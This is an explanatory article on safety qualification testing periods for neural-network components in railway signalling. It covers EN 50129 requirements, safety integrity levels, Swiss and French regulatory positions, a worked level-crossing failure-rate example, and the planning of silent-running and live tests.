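# Safety qualification testing periods for machine-learning components in railway signalling

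## Signalling, learned components and the safety case

During a safety qualification testing period (test period), a new signalling system runs under operating conditions on a working railway before the railway relies on it fully for safety. The tests raise confidence that the system meets its operational, reliability and safety targets. The practice was developed for equipment that followed rules written by engineers. Some proposed systems now contain a part, such as a neural network, whose behaviour is learned from data, and this changes what the tests have to show.

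Railway signalling is the equipment, software and operating rules that control when and where trains may move. A train cannot steer round an obstacle, and at speed it often needs more distance to stop than its driver can see. The railway therefore relies on signalling, rather than the driver's eyesight, to establish that the line ahead is free before a train goes forward.

Much of railway signalling exists to keep trains apart. Engineers traditionally divide a line into sections, and the signals normally admit one train to a section at a time. Track circuits or axle counters detect which sections hold a train. A track circuit passes a small current through the rails, which a train's wheels short-circuit, while an axle counter counts wheels into and out of a section. Where tracks join, movable rails called points guide trains from one track to another. An interlocking, the logic that links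 signals to points, locks the points before it clears a signal and blocks any conflicting route. At level crossings, the signalling warns road users, lowers barriers and, at some sites, checks that nothing stands between the barriers. *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019), which analyses faults at a Moroccan level crossing, divides the installation into a programmable controller and its program, a power and communication network, and the lights, alarms and barriers.

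### Dangerous failures

All of these devices eventually fail, and signal engineers try to design them so that common failures stop trains. In a typical track circuit, current flows through the rails of an empty section and holds a relay up. If a train diverts the current, or a broken wire or dead battery cuts it off, the relay drops and the signal protecting the section stays at red. CENELEC's *Railway Application*, the draft behind the 2026 edition of the European signalling standard EN 50129, defines fail-safe equipment as equipment that can enter or stay in a safe state when it fails; for most signalling, the safe state is a stationary train.

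A dangerous failure is a wrong output that permits an unsafe state, such as a section shown as free while a train is standing in it, or a crossing shown as clear while it is obstructed. The reverse error, an empty section shown as occupied, causes delays but is not counted as a dangerous failure. It still carries some risk, because staff who have to direct trains verbally past a failed signal work with fewer protections than usual.

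Which errors are dangerous depends on what the rest of the system does with the output. EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a position note from the French railway safety authority, describes a camera that films the track ahead of a train and a learned component that sorts the view into one of six classes: no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock or smoke. The train brakes hard for a human, an animal, a tree or a rock. For smoke it accelerates to the maximum permitted speed, because a train that stops beside a lineside fire may catch fire itself. Mistaking a person for a tree therefore makes no difference, since the train brakes either way, but mistaking a person for smoke makes the train speed up. An overall accuracy score is of little use to the safety engineer, who needs the error rates for "no obstacle" and "smoke" in particular.

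### Where railways use learned components

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data. Driverless trains do not always need one. Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, note that automatic metros have run in Kobe and Lille since the 1980s. Those metros depend on a dedicated communication system between train and track, so the operator has to equip the whole line. The newer aim is to run driverless trains on existing tracks, where they must read lineside signals designed for human eyes and detect anything that has strayed or fallen onto the line.

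Most proposals for learned components in signalling concern perception of this kind. Obstacle detection can sit on the train or beside a level crossing. In signal reading, a neural network finds the signal in a camera image and classifies what it shows. Track-clear detection would infer from video or other sensor data that a section is empty, a job that track circuits and axle counters do now. For train location, a learned component could help combine satellite positioning, motion sensors and images to place a train on the right one of several parallel tracks with less equipment on the ground. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) reported in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that the machines then responsible for signalling used no machine learning. They thought it could still be useful there, because processing data close to the sensors avoids the delay of sending them across a network.

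EPSF distinguishes learned components mainly by who makes the decision. A learned component takes part in a safety function when no person systematically checks its output, even when a conventional program already shown to be safe makes the decision but relies on information from the component. A system that examines rails for cracks and suggests maintenance does not take part in a safety function, because a person decides what to do. Braband and Schäbe (2022), in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*, would normally set no formal safety grade for an assistance system that a human can always override.

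That is reasonable for warnings a person can see and question, but EPSF points out that the person has nothing to question when the system fails to give a warning. If the crack detector misses a crack and no other inspection covers that rail, having a human review the warnings adds no protection. Whether a system is "only advisory" therefore depends a good deal on what other information the person has.

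In practice, railways still use learned components only in advisory roles. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), writing from the manufacturer Alstom in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, say that the industry currently applies AI only where safety is not critical. For example, they say it does not use AI to detect obstacles on the rails, because lives are at stake. Their examples of advisory uses include neural networks that predict faults in track circuits and in point machines, the motors that move the points. They also cite a 1991 expert system for interlocking, which counts as artificial intelligence in an older sense of the term, with rules that people wrote and could read.

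### Why checking the program is not enough

The assessment of a conventional program relies on those written rules. If the rules are complete, the code expresses them correctly and the computer executes the code correctly, then, as EPSF puts it, the result will agree with expectations. An assessor can check whether there is a rule that no signal may clear while the points beyond it are unlocked.

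A neural network has a program too, and a fairly short one. In a typical network, each node computes

y = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are inputs (the brightness of pixels, say, or the results of earlier nodes), g is a simple fixed function, and the w's and b are parameters. The program repeats this calculation across many nodes. Braband and Schäbe expect the usual requirements on software to be easy to meet here, since the programmer only has to implement a relatively easy formula. But the same faultless program gives "obstructed" for a picture of a child on a crossing with one set of parameters and "clear" with another. No engineer chose the values. In supervised learning, the usual method for this kind of task, a training procedure runs the network on pictures that already carry the right answer, compares its output with that answer, and adjusts the parameters where the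 two differ. The assessor will search the program in vain for a line about children.

So the evidence also has to cover training, which can go wrong even when the code is right. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three errors. Approximation error arises when the chosen type of network cannot represent the true boundary closely enough, for instance between pictures of a signal at "proceed" and pictures of every other signal. Estimation error arises because the training set is only a sample of what the component will encounter on the railway. Optimisation error remains when training settles on parameters that are better than any close to them but not the best available. EPSF shows the same three errors on a diagram and marks the true boundary as unknown, so nobody can measure the errors directly. Boucault and colleagues consider a formal proof of accuracy hard to envisage with present methods,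 and assume that the safety demonstration will have to be partly statistical.

Statistical testing requires a component that stays the same while evidence is collected. A frozen model is a learned component whose parameters no longer change once testing or service begins. Braband and Schäbe confine their analysis to such models and regard systems that continue learning in operation as far more complicated. EPSF also argues that learning must stop before service, because accident investigators must be able to restore the component to its state at the time of an incident and replay its inputs. A robust recorder must therefore store those inputs.

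A frozen model will ordinarily produce the same output every time it receives the same input on the same equipment. It still has a failure rate because its inputs vary by chance, with what stands on the crossing and with the light and weather. Braband and Schäbe observe that if the model gives a wrong output for a picture during validation, it will do so again for the same picture in service, and probably for similar ones too. According to EPSF, a model whose parameters have not changed can also lose accuracy when sensors age, when someone fits a windscreen with a different tint in front of the camera, or when the railway introduces a new design of signal gantry.

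### Tolerable failure rates and safety integrity levels

Railways set a tolerable functional failure rate (TFFR) for a safety function, which is the highest rate of dangerous failures per hour that they accept. The TFFR counts only failures that lead directly to hazards, so it differs from the failure rate that a reliability analyst may use. The same distinction appears in iESM, a body of guidance on engineering safety management.

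The figure comes from a risk analysis, in which analysts identify a hazard, consider how bad the resulting accident could be, and set a tolerable hazard rate. They then divide that rate among the functions that guard against the hazard, which gives each function its TFFR. If only one function guards against the hazard, the two rates are equal, and many writers use the terms loosely. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues label the bands below as tolerable hazard rates per function, while the EN 50129 text in OVE's *Railway applications* (2019) relates them to the TFFR.

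Each band corresponds to a safety integrity level (SIL), graded from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The last column expresses the rates as the average time between dangerous failures of a single function that runs continuously.

| SIL | TFFR per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | from 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | from 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
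| 2 | from 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| 1 | from 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |

A safety-related function with a TFFR of 10⁻⁵ or higher falls below SIL 1, into what CENELEC calls basic integrity. As a rough guide, Railway-News' *What is Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?* places main-line signalling at SIL 4, low-speed depot signalling at SIL 3, automatic train operation at SIL 2 and a train's speed indicator at SIL 1. To achieve a SIL, the developer must meet its TFFR and also use particular methods of design and checking, because a calculation about worn-out components gives little information about mistakes in the design.

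The safety target for learned perception is not yet fully settled. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) uses a target of 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour for driverless freight trains, which is the upper limit of SIL 3. Railway standards do not yet include an official figure, but the paper predicts that it will be no stricter.

### The safety case and the people behind it

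A safety case is the structured document that sets out the argument and evidence that a system meets its targets and is safe enough for its intended use. In the tradition of EN 50129 it has six parts. The first defines the system, including the version and use that the argument covers. The second and third, the quality management report and the safety management report, describe how the developer organised the work and controlled hazards. The fourth, the technical safety report, explains why the design is safe, including what happens when parts of it fail. The fifth lists the other safety cases on which this one depends, and the sixth states the conclusion.

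Three of these parts contain most of the evidence: quality management, safety management, and functional and technical safety. They match headings in the first edition of the standard, which SIST (2003) published in Slovenia. The current edition, in BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), also separates generic from specific safety cases. A supplier can argue once, in a generic case, that a product is sound, and then argue for each installation that it suits that place. The second argument is important for a camera at a level crossing, since the road layout, background and traffic differ from one crossing to the next.

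Braband and Schäbe divide the technical argument for a learned component into two parts. The first covers the hardware and software that run the trained network, and possibly the tools that computed its parameters. They consider this part relatively easy. The second covers the network's decisions, to which they would assign a share of the TFFR. Some of the evidence for this part can come from the test period.

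The supplier designs the system and usually writes the safety case. The duty holder is accountable for operating the railway within the law. For signalling, the duty holder is often the infrastructure manager, which looks after track and signals. SIST (2007), a technical report since withdrawn, set out the classic division of labour, in which the railway specifies what the system must do and the hazard rate it will tolerate. The supplier then works out an architecture, analyses what could cause each hazard and derives targets for the subsystems.

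An independent assessor examines whether the system meets its safety requirements and judges whether it is fit for purpose. Under CENELEC's definition of independence, the roles must not share an intellectual, commercial or management entity. Finally, a safety authority, such as EPSF in France, authorises operation. EN 50129 leaves the authorisation procedure to the authorities and mostly does not prescribe who does which work, so long as the roles stay independent. An authority will not authorise a neural network on its own. Boucault and colleagues explain that authorisation covers a whole vehicle or a whole fixed installation, so the network has to be justified within the safety argument for the larger system.

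### An illustrative level crossing

The following example and its figures are invented to illustrate the quantities involved. A railway equips its level crossings with cameras. Each time the barriers close, a neural network, frozen before testing began, uses the pictures to classify the crossing as "clear" or "obstructed". A conventional control program lets the train proceed only if the result is "clear". Nobody checks the classification, so the network is part of a safety function even though the control program makes the final decision.

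Each crossing closes 100 times a day, and one closure in 2,000 finds an object on the crossing. Such a closure is a demand, an occasion on which the safety function must act correctly. The railway allows the network to miss at most one object in 1,000. The dangerous failure rate for one crossing follows in three steps:

- demands: 100 × 1/2,000 = 0.05 per day, or one every 20 days
- missed objects: 0.05 × 1/1,000 = 0.00005 per day, or one every 20,000 days
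- dangerous failures per hour: 0.00005 ÷ 24 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶

That rate lies within the SIL 1 band. It means one missed object in about 55 years at a single crossing, but a railway with 500 such crossings should expect one every 40 days. A missed object does not always lead to a collision, because the object may move off or the driver may see it in time. The figure covers only the network, while the TFFR the railway sets for the complete function must also cover failures of the camera and the computer.

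The conversion matters because neural network developers usually quote accuracy per decision. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues put the typical aim at 80 to 99 per cent and observe that this falls short of SIL targets. The comparison needs some care because SIL targets are rates per hour, not percentages of decisions. In the illustrative example, a network that output "clear" at every closure would be right 99.95 per cent of the time and would miss every object. A network that detected 99 per cent of objects would produce about 2 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, too many for SIL 1. To meet SIL 4, the network could miss no more than about one object in 208,000.

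The example assumes SIL 1 for convenience, and a real risk analysis might well set a stricter target. EPSF quotes harmonised European design targets of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour where a failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident and 10⁻⁷ where it could cause a critical one. An applicant can use a less strict target by showing that the existing level of safety is maintained. The example supposes that lights and barriers keep most road users off the track, and that the analysts credited the network with only a modest part of the protection. The result also depends on traffic. At a busy crossing where an object is present in one closure in 200, the same network with the same miss rate would give 2 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which is above the SIL 1 band.

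## What standards and authorities require of the test period

The main European rule on the test period is clause 5.3.12 of EN 50129, the standard that also sets the structure of the safety case. In the 2018 edition (NEN, 2018), the clause is less than a page long and applies to all signalling equipment. It contains nothing specific to machine learning, so a railway that wants to test a neural network has to work out what the general wording requires.

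### Clause 5.3.12 of EN 50129

Under the clause, safety qualification tests increase confidence that the system fulfils its operational requirements and will achieve its reliability and safety targets. They also allow the railway to put the system into operational service before final safety approval, as long as it takes appropriate precautions and monitors the system.

The standard expects safety qualification tests to "increase confidence", a weaker requirement than the one for validation, in which the project has to demonstrate that the system fulfils its safety target. A supplier could complete everything that clause 5.3.12 requires in a period far too short to show, on its own, that a neural network meets its TFFR. The remaining evidence would have to come from other parts of the safety case.

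The duty holder and the supplier agree on the extent and duration of the tests, which they must justify by the system's novelty and complexity. The clause sets no formula or fixed number of hours, trains or crossing closures. It also does not list the SIL as a justification, so a familiar SIL 4 device might get a shorter test period than an unusual SIL 1 device. This makes some sense, because most of the safety argument for a SIL 4 device rests on analysis and strict development methods, while tests on a working railway are good at revealing what designers overlooked. Designers tend to overlook more in new and complex equipment.

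A learned component's novelty is easy to establish, since railways so far use such components only in advisory roles, but its complexity is harder to establish. The standard's rules on pre-existing items define an item as complex if a complete and deterministic functional model of it is impossible or not fully available. A frozen network doesn't fit this definition neatly, because its parameters are all on file and the same image gives the same output, yet nobody can list the images it will classify as "clear" without running it on them. It seems right to treat such a network as complex when setting a test period.

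Both parties to the agreement may want a short test period, the supplier to finish the contract and the duty holder to start using the equipment. The clause gives the independent assessor no say in the length. The assessor must judge whether the project complied with the standard, and may witness tests, so should eventually notice a weak justification for the length, but the tests may be over by then. It is safer to show the assessor the justification before testing begins.

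A project can sometimes avoid repeating tests, because the safety case for one installation may refer to the safety case for another. The argument is fairly short for a conventional interlocking, because the second station runs the same logic as the first. A camera-based function needs a more careful argument. In the level crossing example, results from a site in open country would support a site beside a row of trees only if the supplier could show that shadows and moving branches do not affect the network.

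Under the clause, safety is "not fully assured during the test period" because it depends on evidence that the tests have yet to produce. Before the tests start, the project must write down the conditions and restrictions for controlling any remaining hazards. It must also provide precautions, procedures and monitoring against hazards not yet closed. At the illustrative crossing, a signaller could watch every closure on a screen and make the decision, while the network's output went only to a recorder. The train's safety would then depend on the signaller, so the missing evidence about the network would put nobody at risk.

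The project has to complete the tests before the system operates with full responsibility for safety. Afterwards, the project produces a statement recording the system's operating conditions and its level of authorisation, which can be provisional or final. The technical safety report contains a full description of the tests and their results.

### The 2026 edition

CENELEC approved a new edition of EN 50129 on 20 April 2026, and it appeared in May. The foreword, as printed in BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), lists significant technical changes clause by clause. For clause 5, which covers the development of safety-related systems, the only entry is an update of the requirements and guidance on safety qualification tests. The foreword does not describe the new requirements, but refers readers to Annex G for a detailed comparison with the 2018 text.

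The revision was under way well before then. SIST (2025) issued the November 2024 draft for comment in Slovenia. The draft kept safety qualification tests as clause 5.3.12, and its foreword already listed them among the topics for which the committee had added requirements and guidance.

National standards bodies have until 31 May 2027 to adopt the new edition and until 31 May 2029 to withdraw standards that conflict with it, so both editions may be in use for about three years. A project could plan a long test period under the 2018 clause and seek approval after national bodies have withdrawn it. The duty holder and supplier would do well to name the edition in their agreement and check Annex G before settling the extent and duration of the tests.

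For systems that railways accepted before the 2029 date, the new edition applies to later modifications so far as is reasonably practicable, but not necessarily to the rest of the system. According to BSI, the modified part may then comply with the current edition and the rest with the previous one. For example, if a railway accepted a crossing network in 2028 under the 2018 edition and retrained it in 2030, the new parameters would come under the 2026 edition, while the unchanged camera and computer would stay under the 2018 edition.

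### Verification, validation, commissioning and trials

Engineers use several similar terms for the checks on a new signalling system, but the result of one kind of check cannot simply be used as the result of another. The table lists the differences.

| Activity | What it checks | When and where | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Whether the products of each development phase meet that phase's safety requirements | Throughout development | Verification reports |
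| Validation | Whether the complete system meets its safety requirements and suits its intended use | Planned across the life cycle, in real or simulated conditions | A conclusion on fitness for use |
| Commissioning tests | Whether a particular installation works as designed and connects properly to its neighbours | On site, before the installation enters use | Release for commissioning |
| Safety qualification tests | Whether behaviour under operating conditions supports the operational, reliability and safety targets | On the working railway, before full responsibility for safety | A statement of operating conditions and approval level |
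| Operational trial | Whether the system is suitable and reliable in daily operation | In operation, where the authority asks for a trial | A trial report |

Verification checks each phase against the one before. For the illustrative crossing, a verifier might check that the training set contains the night-time pictures required by the data specification. NEN requires test reports to identify the versions of the hardware, the software and the configuration data. For a neural network, they should also identify the version of the trained parameters.

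Validation is the activity most similar to the safety qualification tests, and the two can share evidence. The validator may use analytical or statistical techniques and may work in a simulated environment, for example by running the network on a large set of labelled images. The test period must take place under operating conditions, with the actual camera on its mast. The evidence therefore includes the effects of lighting, vibration, dirt on the lens and the habits of local road users, even if nobody thought to test for them. However, the test period covers only the cases that happen to occur, whereas a validator can choose rare and difficult ones.

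The standard is also stricter about who validates a system than about who runs its qualification tests. A system's designer may not verify or validate it, and at SIL 3 and SIL 4 the validator must not report to the project manager. Clause 5.3.12 lists the parties that agree on the tests but does not specify which role runs them.

Commissioning tests check the installation as built. At the illustrative crossing, engineers would check that the camera covers the whole area between the barriers and that an "obstructed" output holds the train. They could do this within minutes by parking a van on the crossing. The test would reveal a crossed wire or a badly aimed camera, but would give almost no information about how often the network misses a person lying on the crossing in fog.

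### When tests need approval: the Swiss rule

Switzerland's Federal Office of Transport (BAV) sets out a fairly detailed approval procedure in *Sicherheitsnachweisführung Sicherungsanlagen* (2026), a guideline on safety evidence for signalling. Version 4.0 came into force on 1 May 2026. Its scope includes track-clear detection, train location and the control of level crossings, which make up much of what developers propose to do with learned components. The guideline is not law, and a railway may follow another procedure that complies with the regulations, though BAV warns that this may mean extra work and cost.

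Under the Swiss guideline, the infrastructure manager and the supplier must decide whether a project needs safety qualification tests (*Sicherheitserprobung*) at all, and give reasons, such as novelty and complexity. This goes further than clause 5.3.12, which applies those two grounds to the extent and duration of the tests. A persuasive case for skipping the tests is hard to imagine for the first neural network used to make a safety decision on a railway, but would be much easier to make for a small change to familiar equipment. Any tests must take place on the infrastructure manager's own railway.

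BAV must approve the tests in advance when they take place in live operation and the new equipment performs safety-related functions during them. A footnote ties "safety-related functions" to responsibility for safety in the sense of EN 50129. When this approval is required, the infrastructure manager must submit a test plan at least two months before the tests begin.

Tests in secured areas, as the Swiss operating rules define them, do not need BAV's approval, even if the equipment performs a safety function there. Tests in live operation do not need it either if the equipment performs no safety function. The infrastructure manager still has to write a test plan and carry it out.

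Under this rule, the railway at the illustrative crossing would not need BAV's approval for silent running, when the network's outputs are recorded but cannot affect trains. It would need approval before letting those outputs clear a train over the crossing, even with extra precautions. This is sensible as protection against immediate danger, but it means that a railway could collect a year of recordings before BAV looked closely at how it had chosen the sites and conditions. If BAV then found that the sample left out, for example, winter or the busiest crossings, the railway would have lost a lot of time. It would be prudent to consult BAV early, even where the guideline does not require it.

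The guideline also distinguishes safety qualification tests from the operational trial (*Betriebserprobung*), which is meant to raise confidence that the equipment meets its operational requirements, its reliability targets or both. The description of the trial does not mention safety targets, and a typical trial plan lacks the section on keeping operation safe that a safety qualification test plan contains. Because safety qualification tests serve both of the trial's purposes and also address safety targets, BAV treats them as normally covering the trial, so a railway that has completed them usually does not need a separate one.

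BAV can still demand an operational trial in an individual case, during the procedure for planning approval or for the operating licence. A learned component might warrant one, because a network that stops trains for plastic bags and long shadows could pass the safety part of a test period without causing a dangerous failure and still make the timetable unworkable. The infrastructure manager has to submit a plan for the trial. After the trial, it sends BAV a report with the tests, the results, an evaluation of the findings and updated documents, including the independent expert's report.

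Under the guideline, a successful operational trial, however long, does not replace safety qualification tests, because the trial is not intended to show that the safety target is met.

### Minimum requirements for a learned component

None of these rules was written with neural networks in mind. Braband and Schäbe asked what would follow if a supplier applied them to one anyway. Braband works for the signalling manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the assessment company TÜV Rheinland, so their list reflects the views of people who write safety cases and people who judge them. It begins with four conditions that do not depend on railway standards:

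- The data for training and validation must represent the operating environment.
- The project must have clear rules for anomalies and outliers in the data.
- The operating environment must not change.
- The chosen method must be flexible enough to approximate the true decision function, but it must avoid overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that do not recur elsewhere.

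Five more follow from the CENELEC standards:

- The supplier must validate the AI function together with the system in which it will operate.
- A safety qualification testing period must take place.
- The validation data must not include data from training.
- The software that implements the function, and any relevant tools, must meet the requirements of the SIL.
- The supplier must demonstrate a TFFR, through tests or operational experience for a low SIL and through an analytical model for a higher one.

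The test period and the TFFR appear as separate items. At a low SIL, the same recorded closures might serve for both, if there are enough of them. At a high SIL, the supplier needs an analytical model to demonstrate the failure rate and must also complete a test period, and neither can substitute for the other.

Some items on the list are worded more strictly than they could be applied in practice. Braband and Schäbe use "must" for the test period in the list, but in the body of the article they write that one will "usually" be necessary, which is closer to the Swiss position. A level crossing cannot literally meet the condition that the operating environment must not change, because trees grow and people buy new kinds of vehicle. A workable reading is that conditions must stay within the range the data covered, and that someone must keep checking whether they do. Braband and Schäbe do not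 claim that the list is complete.

They also argue that solving the problem under existing standards may be quicker than waiting for new ones, since the usual assessment procedures would then apply. However, the existing standards require the supplier to hold a test period, carry out validation and demonstrate a failure rate without providing an accepted method for doing these things with a trained network.

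### The French authority's position

In October 2023, an internal working group at EPSF, the French railway safety authority, wrote a note to start a discussion about machine learning. The group stated that EPSF had no expertise in the subject. At that time, neither the French national rules nor the interoperability specifications contained requirements on it.

Regulation (EU) No 402/2013 gives an applicant three ways to show that a risk is acceptable: follow recognised rules of good practice, compare the system with a similar one that has proved safe in the same conditions, or assess the risk explicitly. According to the note, a new learned component has no established rules to follow and no similar system to compare it with, so the applicant has to assess the risk explicitly. This puts more weight on measurements, including those from a test period.

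EPSF then sets four requirements, and it will not authorise a system with a learned component unless the applicant meets them:

- The applicant must be able to determine and demonstrate an accuracy level for each output of the component, within a stated scope of use.
- A monitoring process must ensure that the component keeps this accuracy over time.
- After an incident or accident, investigators must be able to reproduce what the component did.
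- The people who analyse events or work with the component must have the skills and tools to examine its outputs critically.

None of these requirements is itself a test period, but the first depends on the kind of evidence that a test period can supply. The scope of use would include limits on speed, daylight and weather. If the illustrative crossing network were to work at night and in snow, the applicant would need an accuracy level that held in those conditions. EPSF also wants the validation tests to run on the same hardware configuration as the system in service. It would be reasonable to expect the same of a test period, since a better camera than the one used in service could make the network perform better in the test than it will in use.

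In the note, EPSF asks the central practical question of how many tests an applicant should carry out for the results to be statistically significant in relation to the safety objective, but gives no number. It also asks how to show that training data represent reality and whether certification should be reviewed periodically. EPSF thought some of the note's requirements were already achievable and others would probably need further research.

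More recent European work concerns maintenance more than signalling. *Safety considerations for use of artificial intelligence in train maintenance* (2025), from the EU's rail research partnership, Europe's Rail, develops safety requirements for systems that partly automate visual inspection. It therefore gives little guidance on a component that decides whether a train may proceed.

### Software rules and the AI Act

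EN 50716 is the standard for railway software, and the 2026 edition of EN 50129 refers to it for software requirements. CENELEC's draft amendment to EN 50716, dated April 2026, deals with artificial intelligence and machine learning. CENELEC invited comments until 26 June 2026, and the planned publication date is 25 April 2027.

The amendment would add no technical requirements. The working group considered standards for AI in safety-critical fields too immature to justify less restrictive provisions, and limited itself to notes and guidance. Much of the guidance concerns tools that help people write, test and document software. The draft clarifies that the standard's table of software architecture techniques applies to functions that run in the finished system, and not directly to such tools.

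Engineers normally divide system requirements into software requirements, then into components, and check each step against the one before. The draft explains that this method does not work for a learned component inside a safety function, because a trained network has no such chain from a requirement to a piece of software. It states that both the model's software and the algorithm that trains it would need to meet the standard's requirements for the SIL in question, and that additional measures would have to cover the training process and the trained result.

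It names four challenges that engineers cannot yet be confident of solving, either with existing techniques or with those under development:

- making the training data complete and accurate enough
- verifying trained software whose structure nobody can analyse, so that the coverage of the tests remains unknown
- validating that the network has learned the correct function
- dealing with adversarial attacks and with the lack of causal reasoning in the model

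This view is more pessimistic than that of Braband and Schäbe, who consider statistical testing feasible where a railway can collect data automatically. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Braband and Schäbe reserve testing and experience for low SILs and call for an analytical model above them, while the draft refers to SIL functions in general. A test period can only partly address the second challenge, because it can show how the network behaved on the closures that occurred but not what share of its possible behaviour those closures exercised.

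Ireland's Commission for Railway Regulation explains that the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classes AI used as a safety component in a regulated transport system as high-risk and subjects it to strict oversight. However, few articles of the Act as adopted in 2024 apply directly to products covered by the EU's rail interoperability directive, and most of the high-risk requirements would apply to them only through future rail legislation.

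## How a test period is planned and run

BAV's guideline lists the typical contents of a test period plan. Several items need extra detail when the equipment under test includes a learned component.

### Before the first test

Spenneberg and colleagues (2024), writing about fully automatic trains, describe railway field tests as complex, costly and slow, and use other test environments to reduce the need for them. Before a test period starts, engineers should have finished the commissioning tests, and the supplier should have run the frozen model on its validation images, so that simple faults such as a loose cable are found before testing on a working railway.

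The recording equipment needs its own trial. Engineers can record a day of closures, feed the pictures back through the network and confirm that every output matches the original. They should also check that all the clocks agree, because they cannot compare the network's output with another sensor's if the two clocks differ by a minute.

It helps to know how the equipment behaves when nothing is wrong. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026) describes tests of sensors that register when a train runs over an object. The team first ran the vehicle over several sets of points at different speeds, then over the prepared track while it was empty. They then added objects, making two runs per object at each of three speeds. The early runs let them check whether an object's signal differed from the ordinary jolts of points and rail faults. A crossing project could similarly spend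 its first days measuring how often the network reports "obstructed" when the crossing is empty.

### The items in the plan

The plan first identifies the item under test. The item's release note gives the versions of the hardware, software and interfaces, the known faults and restrictions, and the changes since earlier versions. BAV mentions a checksum, a short number computed from a file, as one way to identify software. A learned component needs a separate checksum for its parameters, because the supplier can replace all of them without changing the program.

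The release note should also record the decision threshold. A network usually produces a score, and the program reports "obstructed" when the score passes the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed objects, even though the network is the same. The supplier can list the validation pictures that the network got wrong as known faults.

The plan then sets the place, extent and duration of the tests. The number of trains describes the extent reasonably well for an axle counter, but for a camera and a network the plan should also state which seasons, hours of the day, road layouts and kinds of road user the tests will include. The duration depends on a statistical calculation, which the next section explains.

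Responsibilities during the test period include looking after the reference equipment and labelling the recordings with what was really on the crossing. Tests of conventional equipment rarely require either job. The supplier's developers have a stake in how the recordings are labelled, so the duty holder would do better to give the labelling to people outside the development team.

The guideline lists dependencies without explaining them. At the example crossing, they would include the street lighting, the contractor who cuts back the trees, and the barrier controller, whose "closed" signal triggers the network. If the council replaces orange lamps with white ones halfway through the test period, the pictures before and after the change will be taken in somewhat different light.

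The plan must then set out the tests, their expected results and the criteria for completing them. An engineer can read the expected result for an interlocking from its written rules. For a neural network, the right answer each time the crossing closes depends on what was on the crossing, which someone has to establish separately. The project also needs a written definition of an obstacle, agreed in advance, because otherwise the parties could argue that an object the detector missed was never an obstacle. According to Rail Engineer's *Obstacle detection for level crossings*, a detector should find a small child or a person who has fallen over, but should not mistake newspapers, cardboard boxes or umbrellas that nobody is holding for obstacles.

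One possible pass criterion is that the component should do at least as well as the person it replaces. EU safety rules offer some support for this. According to Tagiew and Balaji (2025), *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, computer vision for driverless trains can follow a simplified approval route if its functions and interfaces are similar to the driver's. But Tagiew and Balaji found few published measurements of how well drivers detect obstacles. For level crossings, RSSB's *Further work on obstacle detection at level crossings (T729)*, a British research project completed in 2010, compared the risk of using obstacle detectors with that of having a signaller do the same check. A railway that adopts the human standard needs a measured miss rate for its signallers to compare with the component's.

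The plan also covers failures and malfunctions. EPSF calls an output accurate only if it is correct and arrives in time for its use. By that definition, a correct "obstructed" output that arrives after the signal has cleared is a dangerous error. The plan should also specify what the control program does when the camera goes dark or no output arrives, and the safe choice is to hold the train.

To choose protective measures, the railway has to identify hazards in the test environment and where the tests interact with live operation. The tests create some of these hazards. For example, a wiring mistake could let a supposedly silent output reach the control program, and staff could be on the track placing test objects when a train comes.

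Operating rules for drivers, signallers and maintenance staff are a separate item. They affect both safety and how well the test results predict performance in service. If technicians clean the camera lens every week during the tests but only twice a year afterwards, the neural network will probably perform better in the tests than it does later.

The next two items are changes to the equipment and the handling of results, especially failed tests. After a change, the project has to decide how much testing to repeat. The two are closely connected for a learned component, because the obvious response to a missed object is to add its picture to the training data, and retraining changes the model. The parties should agree beforehand who sees the results during the tests and who can authorise a change.

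The last item is evidence that the project has met the conditions of its planning approval. BAV requires it only for tests that need BAV's approval.

### Silent running and live use

During silent running, signallers do not see the network's outputs. In live use, the outputs help determine whether a train may proceed, and extra precautions protect against errors.

Hospitals also use silent running to test learned components. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicts how long a child will stay in hospital. Researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran it for six months on 1,052 admissions and stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them, so that the predictions could not affect the length of stay by influencing treatment decisions. These predictions were easier to check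 than those made about a level crossing, because the hospital records when each patient goes home and there is no such record of what was standing on the crossing.

Silent running is good for measuring the component itself. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, it can assess accuracy on incoming cases, technical reliability, delays and possible failure modes, but it cannot directly show that staff workload has fallen. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* adds that it can estimate how often a model will raise an alert.

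Suppose the network at the illustrative crossing wrongly reports "obstructed" at one in every 200 clear closures. Silent running would reveal about one false alarm every two days at each crossing, or 250 a day across 500 crossings. It would not show how long trains would wait, or whether signallers would start to dismiss the alarms. Conventional sensors can also cause considerable disruption. TransportXtra's *New level crossings 'don't work in snow'* (2018) reported that obstacle detectors at British crossings could not distinguish roadside slush from obstacles, and were making parts of the rail network more prone to disruption in snow.

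Live use can also change how often the component has to act. A false alarm keeps the barriers down for longer, and some pedestrians may lose patience and walk round them. The network would then face more demands than it did during silent running, and more of them would involve pedestrians.

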